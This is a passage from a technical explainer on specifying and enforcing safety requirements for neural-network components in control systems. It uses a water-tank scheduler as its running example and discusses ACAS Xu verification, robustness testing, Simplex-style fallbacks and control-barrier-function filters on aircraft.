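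Engineers first allocate some of those requirements to the component, in wording that doesn't depend on the technology used. A backup sensor or a supervising human can reduce what the component must do. Engineers then translate each allocated requirement into properties of the model's output. The guidance illustrates these steps with a car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

| Stage | Requirement in the example |
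|---|---|
| Allocated to the component | When the car is 50 m from the crossing, identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position |
| Translated for the model | Draw no box more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian |
| Performance | Locate the specified feature within 5 pixels; identify any person present with an accuracy of at least 0.93 |
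| Robustness | Perform as required in the defined range of lighting, and whatever the person's pose |

Domain experts then review the translated requirements, or engineers simulate a system that obeys them and check that it behaves safely.

This last check is important because each step loses some of the requirement's meaning. The rule about boxes applies only to boxes the network draws, so a network that misses a pedestrian still complies with it. The figure of 0.93 is ambiguous. If it means the share of images classified correctly, and people appear in 5% of the images, a network that always outputs "nobody" scores 0.95. If it means the share of people found, the requirement allows the network to miss seven in every hundred. The example includes no calculation that links 0.93 to a tolerable number of collisions.

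Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what they manage to state, and they warn against relying on a single measure. Errors also differ in their consequences. For example, misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than misreading it as 30.

Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023), in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, object to component measures more generally, because safety is a property of the whole system. They applied STPA to a model of the scoring systems that many US states use to flag patients who may misuse prescription drugs. These systems are meant to prevent addiction and overdoses, but the scores predict whether drugs will be diverted to illegal use. A score could therefore meet any accuracy requirement for predicting diversion while overdose deaths rose. The analysts worked from public documents, without access to a real scoring system,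 but the mismatch does not depend on the system's internal details.

Their objection applies to measures chosen without a hazard in mind. A tester still needs something to measure, and AMLAS at least requires each measure to trace back to a system requirement. C-1 can be restated for the network almost unchanged. For every level reading at or above 4.70 m, the network's output must not be "open inlet".

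### Limits on outputs: the collision-avoidance networks

A requirement of this kind specifies a region of inputs and the outputs permitted there. The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn away from an intruder. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) gives the table's size as over 2 GB, too large for older aircraft computers. Researchers trained neural networks to imitate the table in about 3 MB.

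The replacement consists of 45 small networks. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs. That network takes five measurements: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five possible outputs are no turn and a weak or strong turn to either side.

In 2017, researchers used a program called Reluplex to formally check ten properties of these networks. According to *UR4NNV* (2024), a paper on verification methods, each property requires every input within a stated region to produce an output within a safe region. The third property, for instance, requires a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A proof covers every input in the region, including those no tester would think to try.

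Christensen, Stefani and colleagues note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) that the computation Reluplex needs grows exponentially with network size. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. By 2023, the organisers of an annual competition allowed about two minutes for each of 186 such checks, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023).

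Satisfying these properties still does not prove that the aircraft will stay apart. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that each property covers only one run of the network, but a collision results from many pieces of advice and the aircraft's movements between them. They started from every state in which the aircraft are dangerously close and worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states from which the networks' advice would lead there. They rounded the aircraft's states to a grid to make the search manageable. If the search reached a state beyond the system's operating range of about 60,000 feet, the aircraft could fly from a normal start into a collision.

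The search found such paths, and after refining the grid, Bak and Tran found cases in which the networks failed without any rounding. They had assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flies straight. Those assumptions would weaken a proof of safety, but they make the failures stronger evidence against the networks because they describe easy conditions.

Results for related networks vary. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) verified the safety of two simplified, open-source versions, one for turning and one for climbing or descending. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) reports that other researchers had both proved and disproved the correctness of the climbing version in special cases. These results need not conflict, since they concern different networks and assumptions,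 but they don't show that ACAS networks are safe in general.

The 2024 paper also suggests a way to avoid analysing the flight and the network together. Mathematicians first prove which advice is safe indefinitely, given the physics, and a tool then checks that the network gives only that advice. C-1 has the same structure. Its 4.70 m figure already allows for the valve's delay and the sensor's error, so checking single outputs supports conclusions about the water level as long as the assumptions about delay and error hold.

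### When the old table is the reference

Engineers can compare the ACAS Xu networks with the table they replace, which is an unusual advantage. Christensen and colleagues use this comparison in a design called a safety net. They run the network on every entry in the table and store each input for which its answer is wrong. In operation, the system first checks whether the current input is among the stored exceptions and uses the network only if it is not.

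On the open-source versions, the best network designs reproduced at least 97% of the table, and the stored exceptions covered the rest. For turning, the combined system took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table, and for climbing and descending it took up more than ten times less. Only the network combined with its list of exceptions meets the requirement "agree with the table".

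The "100% correct" result applies only at the table's grid points, and an aircraft will rarely be exactly at one. An earlier version of the design certified whole regions between grid points, but only for fixed speeds and aircraft at the same height. The full specifications also describe a space up to 10,000 times larger than these demonstration tables.

A learned component that agrees with its reference also reproduces the reference's mistakes, so an exact copy of an unsafe table would pass every comparison with that table. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* notes that researchers had shown that the original proposal for ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, was unsafe.

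An owner with such a table may not need a neural network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) compresses the tables into graphs of yes-or-no tests. Engineers can check a property by combining it with the graph and seeing whether any violating case remains. This works even for properties that relate several inputs to each other, such as "the intruder is faster than our aircraft". The usual methods for checking neural networks handle these properties poorly because they set bounds on each input separately.

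For many upgrades, the old controller could serve the same purpose as the table, but not for all of the tank's behaviour, because the owner is paying for a controller that fills the tank at times when the old one would not.

### Error rates in each scenario

If nobody can prove a limit, a team can set a maximum error rate for each scenario. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to controllers that learn by trial and error. It argues that engineers usually cannot say whether a single action in a single state is safe, so requirements should describe whole sequences of actions.

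Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle with three requirements. It must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in risky zones, and collide with an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. The developers tested it from random starting positions, and a separate verification team added ones close to the obstacle.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in risky zones | Collisions |
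|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 random starts | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verification team, 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verification team, 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |

The vehicle appeared to pass until the verification team looked at the difficult scenario separately and found that it failed two of the three requirements there. An error rate therefore needs to be tied to a stated scenario, or good results in easy cases will hide failures in hard ones.

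The tests also show how a requirement can change between writing and checking. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but both teams compared it with an average. If a fifth of missions spent 60 steps in risky zones and the rest spent five, the average would be 16 and the vehicle would pass. The paper's formal version of the requirements also swaps the codes for "collided" and "reached the goal", so read literally it requires a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest that the team checked the intended version, but requirements in mathematical notation need the same review as those in plain words.

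The argument about sequences holds for a vehicle whose designers do not know which states lead to trouble. The tank's designers can identify those states, because the level, the valve's closing time and the maximum flow determine how far the water can still rise. C-1 can therefore be used to judge each command separately.

### Robustness when no reference exists

Hu and colleagues use human performance as the reference because no table lists the correct answer for every photograph. If a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's either. A robustness requirement of this type needs to specify the change, its maximum size and what must stay the same.

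They score each change to an image from 0 to 1 by how much of the visible information it destroys. A change that people can't see, or that improves the picture, scores 0. They set the limit at the point where human performance drops significantly. To find it, they showed about 2,000 people images for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car. The experiment covered eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and altered brightness.

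For frost, the experiment gave two requirements:

- Correctness: for changes of up to 0.84, the network's accuracy on frosted images must be at least its accuracy on the originals.
- Consistency: for changes of up to 0.91, the network must keep its original answer at least as often as it does for barely altered images.

The consistency requirement needs no correct labels, so a team can check it on images from the working system that nobody has labelled.

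None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some failed clearly, including one whose accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed. Others may have failed only because the test was strict. To pass, a network had to do better on altered images than on the originals by more than chance would explain, so one that did equally well on both would rarely have passed. ResNet50, a common network, lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under added noise, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points, which is weak evidence of any loss.

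A component can also satisfy the correctness requirement while being wrong most of the time. In Hu and colleagues' own illustration, ResNet50 meets the requirement because it recognises a third of the original images and a third of the brightened ones. A safety requirement would also need a minimum accuracy.

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 7,718 people and 14 kinds of image change. No network matched human performance over the whole range, though training on altered images helped. The networks date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The method covers only changes to pixels, such as noise and blur. It does not cover a person who is lying down or half hidden behind a pipe, and such cases may matter more than frost in an upgraded plant.

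### Data coverage, uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs

The remaining kinds of requirement concern the component's training and what it reports about itself.

AMLAS sorts data requirements into four kinds. Relevant data are collected under conditions like those in service, for example with the camera mounted at the same height. Complete data cover the whole operating domain, such as every time of day. Accurate data have correct labels, and balanced data contain enough of each important group. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for predicting kidney failure for which 93.6% of the training data came from men, although doctors would use it for women too.

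A reviewer can check such requirements by counting, before anyone trains a network. But they constrain only the data and do not specify how the network must behave. A network can still learn the wrong behaviour from a complete and balanced set of examples.

Calibrated uncertainty means that a component's stated probabilities match how often it turns out to be right. If a network predicts with 99% probability that a pedestrian will move to one of a set of places, the pedestrian must do so in 99% of such cases. A controller can then act more cautiously when the probability is low. A team must also require accuracy, because a network can be calibrated and still be useless. If a person appears in 2% of images, a network that outputs 2% for every image is perfectly calibrated but detects nobody. Calibration also depends on the mix of situations the network encounters, so a calibrated network may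 no longer be calibrated after the plant changes.

The National Academies also propose that each learned component have a detector for unfamiliar inputs, and that the system as a whole have a detector that recognises when the system has left its operating domain. To train the domain detector, engineers collect examples of every way the system could leave the domain, then set the detector to catch nearly all of them without too many false alarms. The committee notes that collecting unfamiliar examples is paradoxical, because a team that has them will usually train the component on them, which makes them familiar.

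These detectors also make errors. A network learns only the features it needs for its task, so it may not represent the feature that distinguishes a new object from familiar ones. According to Finding 3-7, the detectors rely on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment. A requirement to detect 99% of unfamiliar inputs can be tested only on the unfamiliar inputs that testers thought of.

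### Measured inputs and perceived conditions

Whether requirements can be stated for the learned component itself usually depends on whether an engineer can write the dangerous condition as a formula in terms of the component's inputs. This is possible for "the level reading is at or above 4.70 m", but not for "a person is present" when the input is an image.

Suppose the owner wants a camera to check that nobody is inside the tank before staff refill it after cleaning. It is easy to write that giving "open inlet" while a person is in the tank is an unsafe control action. But the camera's network receives pixel values, and no one can list the combinations that show a person. With a million pixels and 256 shades each, the number of possible images has about 2.4 million digits. The requirement therefore has to use labelled examples and error rates, and people decide what the labels mean.

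The National Academies give the same example with a car in an image, so their pessimism about current components is more convincing for perception than for a small controller like the tank's. But it can still apply to a small controller, because one with three inputs cannot respond to a danger that none of them reveals, such as a frozen level sensor.

An owner can sometimes replace a perceived condition with a measured one. Each worker who enters the tank could take a key from a board, and the inlet could stay locked until every key is back. "All keys are on the board" is a formula in measured inputs. It can still be wrong, for instance if someone enters without taking a key, but an engineer can specify and test the lock completely.

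### Six requirements for the tank's scheduler

The tank's engineers call the learned inlet controller the scheduler because it chooses when to fill the tank. It commands the valve, and for the fifth requirement we assume it also reports the probability that the pump will stop within the next hour.

| Requirement | Kind | Can the engineers check it? |
|---|---|---|
| S-1: At every reading from 4.70 m upwards, for either pump status and any price, the scheduler must not give "open inlet". | Limit on outputs | Yes, completely |
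| S-2: In each listed scenario, the reading may fall to the low limit with the pump running on at most 1 night in 100. | Error rate | In part: simulated nights give an estimate |
| S-3: With the same pump status and price, a higher reading must never change the command from closed to open. | Robustness | Yes, completely |
| S-4: The training data must include at least 200 fills with the pump off in every combination of five price bands and ten starting levels. | Data coverage | Yes, by counting, but this does not establish safe behaviour |
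| S-5: Of the hours to which the scheduler gives a 10% chance of a pump stop, between 5% and 15% must contain one. | Calibrated uncertainty | In part: only from records, and only while the plant stays the same |
| S-6: The scheduler must raise an alarm when conditions are outside its operating domain. | Detection of unfamiliar inputs | In part: only for changes that its inputs reveal |

The engineers can check S-1 without special software. Suppose the level arrives in steps of 1 cm and the price takes one of 1,000 values. The highest possible reading is 5.05 m, the overflow level plus the sensor's error. That gives 36 readings, two pump states and 1,000 prices, or 72,000 combinations, and a computer can run the network on all of them. If the scheduler keeps no memory of earlier inputs and can receive no other values, this check amounts to a proof. It covers only the version they tested, so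 the engineers need to repeat it after each retraining.

S-3 allows one change in the command and rules out a scheduler that closes the inlet at 4.0 m and opens it again at 4.3 m. A simpler version, "a change of 0.05 m in the reading must not change the command", is impossible to satisfy. With the pump running, C-3 requires an open inlet at the low limit and C-1 requires a closed one at 4.70 m, so the command has to change somewhere in between.

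S-4 strengthens D-1, the earlier rule about training data, which a single fill with the pump off would satisfy.

S-6 is the weakest of the six. If every price in the training data was positive, a simple range check will catch a negative one. But if a contractor fits a wider inlet pipe, the tank will fill faster and 4.70 m will no longer be low enough. The level, pump status and price will all look ordinary, and the scheduler has no other input that would reveal the change.

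Some of the tank's existing constraints do not suit the scheduler. C-2 depends on whether the level signal is valid, so the engineers have to add signal validity as an input before they can check the constraint. C-5 compares the present reading with the one from 10 seconds earlier, so a network that receives only the present reading cannot comply, however well it is trained. The engineers could give the network past readings too, but the comparison is a single subtraction, which a few lines of ordinary code can perform outside the network.

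## Enforcing safety limits outside the learned component

The ordinary code that checks C-5 can sit between the scheduler and the valve and enforce the tank's other limits too. Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance. A monitor tracks the process state and the main controller's requested command. A decision rule determines whether that command is acceptable, and a safe command replaces it if not. Here, the wrapper means the monitor, the decision rule and the safe command together.

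*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the terrain. The main controller was a person, but the arrangement also suits a neural network, because the monitor needs only the state and the requested command, not the reasoning behind it.

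This makes verification easier because engineers verify the wrapper, which is usually simpler than the controller, and don't have to verify it again when the controller changes. But Hobbs, Mote and colleagues warn that run-time assurance does not replace confidence in the main controller. Suppose the tank's wrapper fails on one demand in 1,000. One dangerous request would get through about every 1,000 years if the scheduler made one a year, but about every three years if it made one every night. The earlier check of S-1 is therefore still worth doing.

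### Where the 4.70 m limit comes from

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains all states currently within the limits, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the system can stay within them. Their example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. Similarly, a tank at 4.90 m with the inlet open and the pump off is in the constraint set but not in the safe set.

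To find the edge of the safe set, the engineers calculate how far the water can rise after a close command in the worst case, with the inlet fully open and the pump off.

| Allowance | Calculation | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the valve moves | 5 s × 0.02 m/s | 0.10 m |
| Flow while the valve closes | 15 s × 0.01 m/s on average | 0.15 m |
| Sensor reading too low | given | 0.05 m |
| Total | | 0.30 m |

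Subtracting 0.30 m from the overflow level of 5.0 m gives 4.70 m, but this does not allow for the wrapper's reaction time. If the wrapper checks the level once a second, the water can rise another 0.02 m between checks, so the wrapper has to act at 4.68 m to keep the same protection.

### Switching to a fallback

The Simplex architecture is a widely used switching design with an unverified advanced controller, a baseline controller proven safe, and a decision module that chooses between them.

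*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a ground rover whose baseline controller only brakes. A rover moving at speed v with maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 2 m/s and 1 m/s² that is 2 m, so braking prevents a collision only if the nearest obstacle is farther away. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe. The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller before a command takes the system out of this region.

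The simplest baseline for the tank is to close the inlet. With the pump off and the inlet fully open, this baseline's recoverable region ends at a reading of 4.70 m.

In the traditional design, the baseline controller keeps control after a switch. Phan and colleagues add rules for handing control back. The decision module can simulate the next period of operation and hand control back only if no new switch would follow, or it can wait until the state is well away from the boundary. Without such a rule, a sensor reading that fluctuates around 4.70 m could repeatedly open and close the tank's valve.

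They also retrain the neural controller while the baseline controller is active. Retraining would not be worthwhile for the tank because each new version would need its own check of S-1.

One of their experiments is relevant to teams that train a controller with the wrapper in place. They trained controllers to balance a simulated pendulum for a million time steps, then tested them from 1,000 random starting states. In one method, a safe action replaced each unrecoverable one, and training used the replacement as its example. These controllers produced unrecoverable actions in every test run. In the other method, training penalised the unrecoverable action and ended the attempt safely, and the controllers produced no unrecoverable actions in testing. A likely reason is that the first method never showed the controllers the consequences of their own bad actions. The evidence comes from one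 simple system, but it suggests that training for the tank's controller should penalise every request that the wrapper has to correct.

### The old controller as the fallback

The tank's owner could use the old programmable controller as the baseline controller. It has run the valve for years, the staff know it, and it is still in the cabinet, so keeping it as the fallback seems cheap and cautious.

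A baseline controller can be relied on only within its recoverable region, however, and nobody has established that region for the old controller. Its service record covers only the states that the old plant visited. For example, the archive might contain only readings between 2.0 and 4.5 m and almost no data on filling with the pump off. The scheduler will take the tank into states outside this record, where the fallback is most likely to be needed.

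| State when the old controller takes over | What it would probably do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4.69 m, pump off, inlet fully open | Close the inlet at once, because of the pump line | An overflow, if the handover comes a second or two late |
| 4.69 m, pump off, but the signal shows it running | Depends on the target level, because the pump line does not act | The inlet stays open if the target is higher than the reading |
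| 0.6 m, pump running, inlet shut | Open the inlet | The archive has no example of how soon it would do so |
| Level signal invalid, pump running | Depends on code that has rarely run | It has no means of stopping the pump, which C-4 requires |

A shared sensor adds another weakness. If the wrapper switches to the old controller because the level reading is false, the old controller acts on the same false reading, much as Ariane 5's backup unit ran the same software as its main one. The old controller may also add up past deviations from its target, as many regulators do. During hours in standby while the scheduler runs, that total can grow large and make the old controller's first command extreme.

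The engineers can establish the recoverable region by running a spare controller against a simulated tank. Levels in 1 cm steps up to 5.05 m, two pump states and valve positions in 5% steps give about 21,000 handovers to test, plus the false signals. Testing the whole range is feasible, but proving that closing the inlet prevents overflow takes only three lines of arithmetic. It is therefore sensible to use the closed valve to protect against overflow and to keep the old controller for supplying water when the scheduler is out of service, with the wrapper still active around it.

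### Checking the fallback at every step

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need to prove the baseline controller safe in advance. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers act on physical processes.) Their decision module always holds a stored plan that it has already checked. Each step runs as follows:

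1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller builds a plan that starts with this command and ends with one that the system can repeat forever.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If every state is safe, this plan replaces the stored one.
4. The system carries out the next command of whichever plan is now stored.

If the simulation finds a problem or takes too long, the module drops the new plan and continues with the old one. If the system starts with a safe plan, it has a safe plan at every step, because the module replaces a safe plan only with another safe plan. This holds even if both controllers are faulty.

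In the tank example, each step lasts one second and the pump is off. The proposed plan is to open the inlet for one second, then close it and keep it closed. The water rises 0.02 m in the first second and another 0.25 m while the valve responds, and the sensor may read 0.05 m low, so the module accepts the plan up to a reading of 4.68 m. Above that, it carries out the stored plan, which closes the inlet.

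If the inlet valve stays closed while the pump is running, the tank runs dry. A safe plan would have to end with the valve closed and the pump stopped, so the wrapper needs authority over both.

This design also gives the old controller a better role, because a software copy of it could propose the plans. The copy could even be rebuilt from logs and have mistakes in its rarely used branches. The module checks the actual commands before storing them, so a mistake in the copy could reduce performance but not safety.

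The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the process. A module that rejects every proposal would trivially satisfy the guarantee, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove a theorem about when the advanced controller keeps control. Their demonstrations are simulations. In one, 15 F-16s cross a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart, even though the neural networks guiding them sometimes issue unsafe commands.

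### Filtering the request

Switching replaces the whole command. A filter changes it by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe. The usual version relies on a control barrier function, a formula that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, give the filter in this form:

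u_act = the u that minimises ‖u_des − u‖², subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

| Symbol | Meaning | On the tank |
|---|---|---|
| x | State of the process | Level, in metres |
| u_des | Command that the main controller requests | Inflow that the scheduler requests |
| u | Any command that the actuator can carry out | Any inflow from 0 to 0.2 m³/s |
| u_act | Command that the filter sends | Inflow that the valve must deliver |
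| ‖u_des − u‖ | Size of the change to the request | Difference between the two inflows |
| h(x) | Barrier function | 4.70 − level |
| L_f h(x) | Rate at which h changes without any command | Outflow ÷ 10 |
| L_g h(x) u | Rate of change that the command adds | −inflow ÷ 10 |
| α(h(x)) | Allowance that grows with h and is zero when h is zero | 0.05 × (4.70 − level) |

The first two terms of the constraint add up to the rate of change of the margin h. The constraint lets the margin shrink quickly far from the limit, where α is large, but prevents it from shrinking at the limit, where α is zero. A system with several limits has one inequality for each.

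Putting in the tank's values and multiplying by its cross-section of 10 m² gives:

inflow ≤ outflow + 10 × 0.05 × (4.70 − level)

At 4.5 m with the pump stopped, the limit is 0 + 10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.1 m³/s. The filter reduces a scheduler request of 0.2 m³/s to 0.1 m³/s and passes a request of 0.08 m³/s unchanged.

| Level | Limit with the pump stopped | Limit with the pump running |
|---|---|---|
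| 4.30 m | 0.20 m³/s | No restriction |
| 4.50 m | 0.10 m³/s | No restriction |
| 4.70 m | 0 | 0.20 m³/s |
| 4.90 m | 0 | 0.10 m³/s |
| 5.00 m | 0 | 0.05 m³/s |

The factor of 0.05 per second has to be low enough that the valve can close as fast as the permitted inflow falls. With this value, the permitted inflow falls by at most 0.01 m³/s each second during a fill, and the valve can reduce the inflow by 0.013 m³/s each second. A factor of 0.1 would require a reduction of 0.02 m³/s each second, which the valve cannot deliver. The valve also has to hold partly open positions, so the owner cannot use this filter if the valve can only be open or shut.

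With a plain cut-off and an accurate sensor, the valve starts to close at 4.70 m and the water stops rising at 4.95 m. With the filter, the inflow tapers off and the water stops rising near 4.70 m, which leaves the whole 0.30 m margin for faults.

### When the pump signal is wrong

The filter's finer control comes from the outflow term, which depends on the pump signal. Suppose a relay contact sticks and the signal shows "running" while the pump is off. At 4.70 m, the filter now permits an inflow of 0.2 m³/s to match an outflow that doesn't exist, so the water keeps rising. The filter reduces the inflow as the level rises, but would cut it to zero only at 5.10 m. Even with a valve that responds instantly, the tank overflows 28 seconds after the water passes 4.70 m, and 50 litres a second then spill onto the floor.

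A simple cut-off uses only the water level. It closes the valve at 4.70 m regardless of the pump signal, and the water stops at or below 5.0 m.

The filter as written also breaches C-1, even with a correct signal, because it allows an open inlet at 4.70 m while the pump runs. Removing the outflow term solves both problems by making the limit 0.5 × (4.70 − level), whether or not the pump is running. This has little effect on operation, because the level cannot rise while the pump runs. The only change is that a full tank falls to 4.30 m before the inlet balances the pump.

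The filter also interferes with C-5, whose test for a frozen sensor requires the inlet to be *fully open* for 10 seconds. Above 4.30 m the filter holds the inlet partly shut, so the test never starts. If the sensor freezes at 4.50 m with the pump off, the filter keeps admitting 0.1 m³/s and the tank overflows in under a minute. The engineers therefore have to rewrite C-5 in terms of the water admitted. Adding a wrapper also changes the control structure, so the analyst has to repeat the fourth step of STPA for the wrapper.

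For a more complicated process, h may be too difficult to write by hand, so some researchers train a neural network to supply it. The barrier function is then itself a learned component. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, describe a monitor that checks such a function during operation, and only in the region the system could reach soon. The monitor must finish each check before the next observation and look ahead by two observation intervals plus the time the fail-safe needs. For the tank, with one observation a second and a valve that takes 20 seconds to close, the monitor must look 22 seconds ahead. They tested it in a case study of two satellites meeting in orbit. The monitor detects a bad barrier function but relies on a separate fail-safe to respond.

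### A hazard analysis of a wrapped neural controller

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues give the fullest published example of this kind of analysis among the works discussed here. They applied STPA to a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash before anyone had built the system. In the test, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. The candidate aircraft are the X-62 VISTA (a modified F-16) and a Learjet; both already carry equipment for testing experimental controllers.

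Three safeguards surround the network. A barrier filter prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a geofence, a boundary on the map. An envelope monitor disconnects the experiment if quantities such as airspeed or angle of attack leave a restricted range. A safety pilot on board can take over at any time. Have Leash is also an upgrade in which new protection has to work inside what the aircraft already had, because the envelope monitor is part of its existing equipment.

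The analysis lists five losses: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the mission's goals. Six hazards lead to these losses.

| Hazard | Losses |
|---|---|
| The aircraft comes too close to another aircraft or terrain | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage |
| The aircraft loses control | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage |
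| The aircraft leaves its permitted airspace | The same three, and the consequences of entering prohibited airspace |
| The aircraft manoeuvres too aggressively for its structure or pilot | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage |
| The aircraft does not keep the test data | Mission failure |
| The aircraft does not carry out the planned operations | Mission failure |

Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint, as with the tank. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues then add four "soft" constraints, which are desirable but which the filter does not enforce:

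- Within 500 feet of the lead, the wingman's nose should stay at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail, and the wingman should stay in the half of the sky behind the lead.
- Within 500 feet, the wingman should fly no higher than the lead, so that the safety pilot can see it.
- Between 100 and 300 feet, the wingman should close in at less than 10 feet per second.
- The wingman should stay 50 feet away from the lead's path over the last 60 seconds, to avoid its jet wash.

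Soft constraints suit conditions that become more dangerous with time. For example, crossing the jet wash briefly may be harmless, but staying in it can cause a loss of control. Training penalizes violations of these constraints, and the safety pilot watches for them. But classifying a constraint as soft leaves a person, rather than the filter, to guard against part of a real hazard. Nobody is at the tank's valve at night, so its engineers should not classify a limit as soft if breaking it can cause an overflow.

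The tables of unsafe control actions cover the network, the filter and the links around them. These are the main entries for the network and the filter.

| Source | Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Gives a command that would cause a collision, loss of control, a geofence violation or harm, or would trip the envelope monitor | Training ignored the safety constraints | Train with penalties for soft constraints and envelope limits, with the filter running, or both |
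| Network | Gives no command | A fault in the network | Output a default value and notify the pilot |
| Network | Gives a command too early or too late | Components fall out of step | Use the same clock |
| Filter | Gives an unsafe command | The aircraft is in a state the filter was not designed for | Protect across the whole range that the envelope monitor allows |
| Filter | Gives an unsafe command | A position report is wrong | Check inputs against history and aircraft limits, and alert the pilot |
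| Filter | Gives an unsafe command | One part uses feet per second and another knots | Match the units and format that the receiver expects |
| Filter | Gives a command too late | The calculation overruns | Finish within part of the allotted time |
| Filter | Gives no command when one is needed | No safe command exists | Alert the pilot |
| Filter | Gives no command when one is needed | Someone turns it back on when the aircraft is already too close | Check the distances first and warn the crew |

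Both parts also have an entry for failing to record data. Other tables cover the remaining controllers. The switch that selects between the filter and the pilot must default to the pilot if it develops a fault or receives no signal. The pilot's commands need two to four redundant paths. The pilot should end the test after losing sight of the lead aircraft for too long. The envelope monitor can disconnect the experiment needlessly when noise pushes a reading over a limit, or fail to disconnect it when it should. The link from the lead aircraft alone has more than 40 numbered requirements, most of which repeat the same few checks for each variable in the aircraft's position report.

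The analysis also changed the design. It revealed missing feedback, such as the network's status on the pilot's display, and led to a check that the aircraft starts far enough from the geofence and the lead for the filter to protect it. The tank needs the same check, since a wrapper switched on at 4.90 m with the inlet open cannot prevent the overflow.

Many of the requirements are not yet testable. "Reasonableness check" and "as reliable as possible" have no pass criterion, and "violates safe separation" names an outcome instead of the context that the STPA handbook calls for. Values still have to be set for the rates of missed interventions and false alarms, the filter's speed and its tolerance of noise. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues describe the requirements as early work. The option of training with penalties, the filter or both also seems too permissive, because in the pendulum experiment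 that choice determined whether the controller was safe on its own.

The proposed treatment of a missing command also needs more thought. If the network stops sending commands, the filter would reuse the last one, with no stated time limit. If the scheduler crashed after sending "open inlet", the tank would keep filling until the wrapper stopped it.

### What has flown since

A barrier-based safety system called Guardrails has since flown on the X-62, one of the two aircraft considered for Have Leash. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe testing it in 14 scenarios over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base. The system enforced limits on g-force and altitude, a geofence, and combinations of these. They report that it kept the aircraft within every limit, even when the pilot gave commands meant to break them. They believe it was the first use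 of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

Guardrails predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, and calculates how close that path would come to a limit. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command, using a factor that ranges from 0 (full pilot control) to 1 (full backup control). This avoids the minimisation above, which takes a lot of computation for a detailed aircraft model.

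These flights show that such a system can run on a real aircraft fast enough to restrain a determined pilot. They do not settle the Have Leash case, because a person gave the commands and the limits did not include distance from another aircraft. Five flights by the system's own developers also provide little evidence about rare failures.

Tests with neural networks have been smaller or simulated. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a filter around a neural controller in a simulation of the X-62, with another aircraft ahead. After its developers tuned it, the filter kept the simulated X-62 safe.

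Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) tested learned controllers and a safety filter on physical hardware in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*. They trained 20 neural controllers to fly one spacecraft around another and inspect it, then ran four of them on small drones that flew in a cage and imitated the spacecraft's motion. A barrier filter enforced limits on distance and speed that the training had not included. They report that both the controllers and the filter coped with real disturbances. A further filter stopped the drones from hitting the walls or each other, so a mistake in the filter under test would have done little damage.

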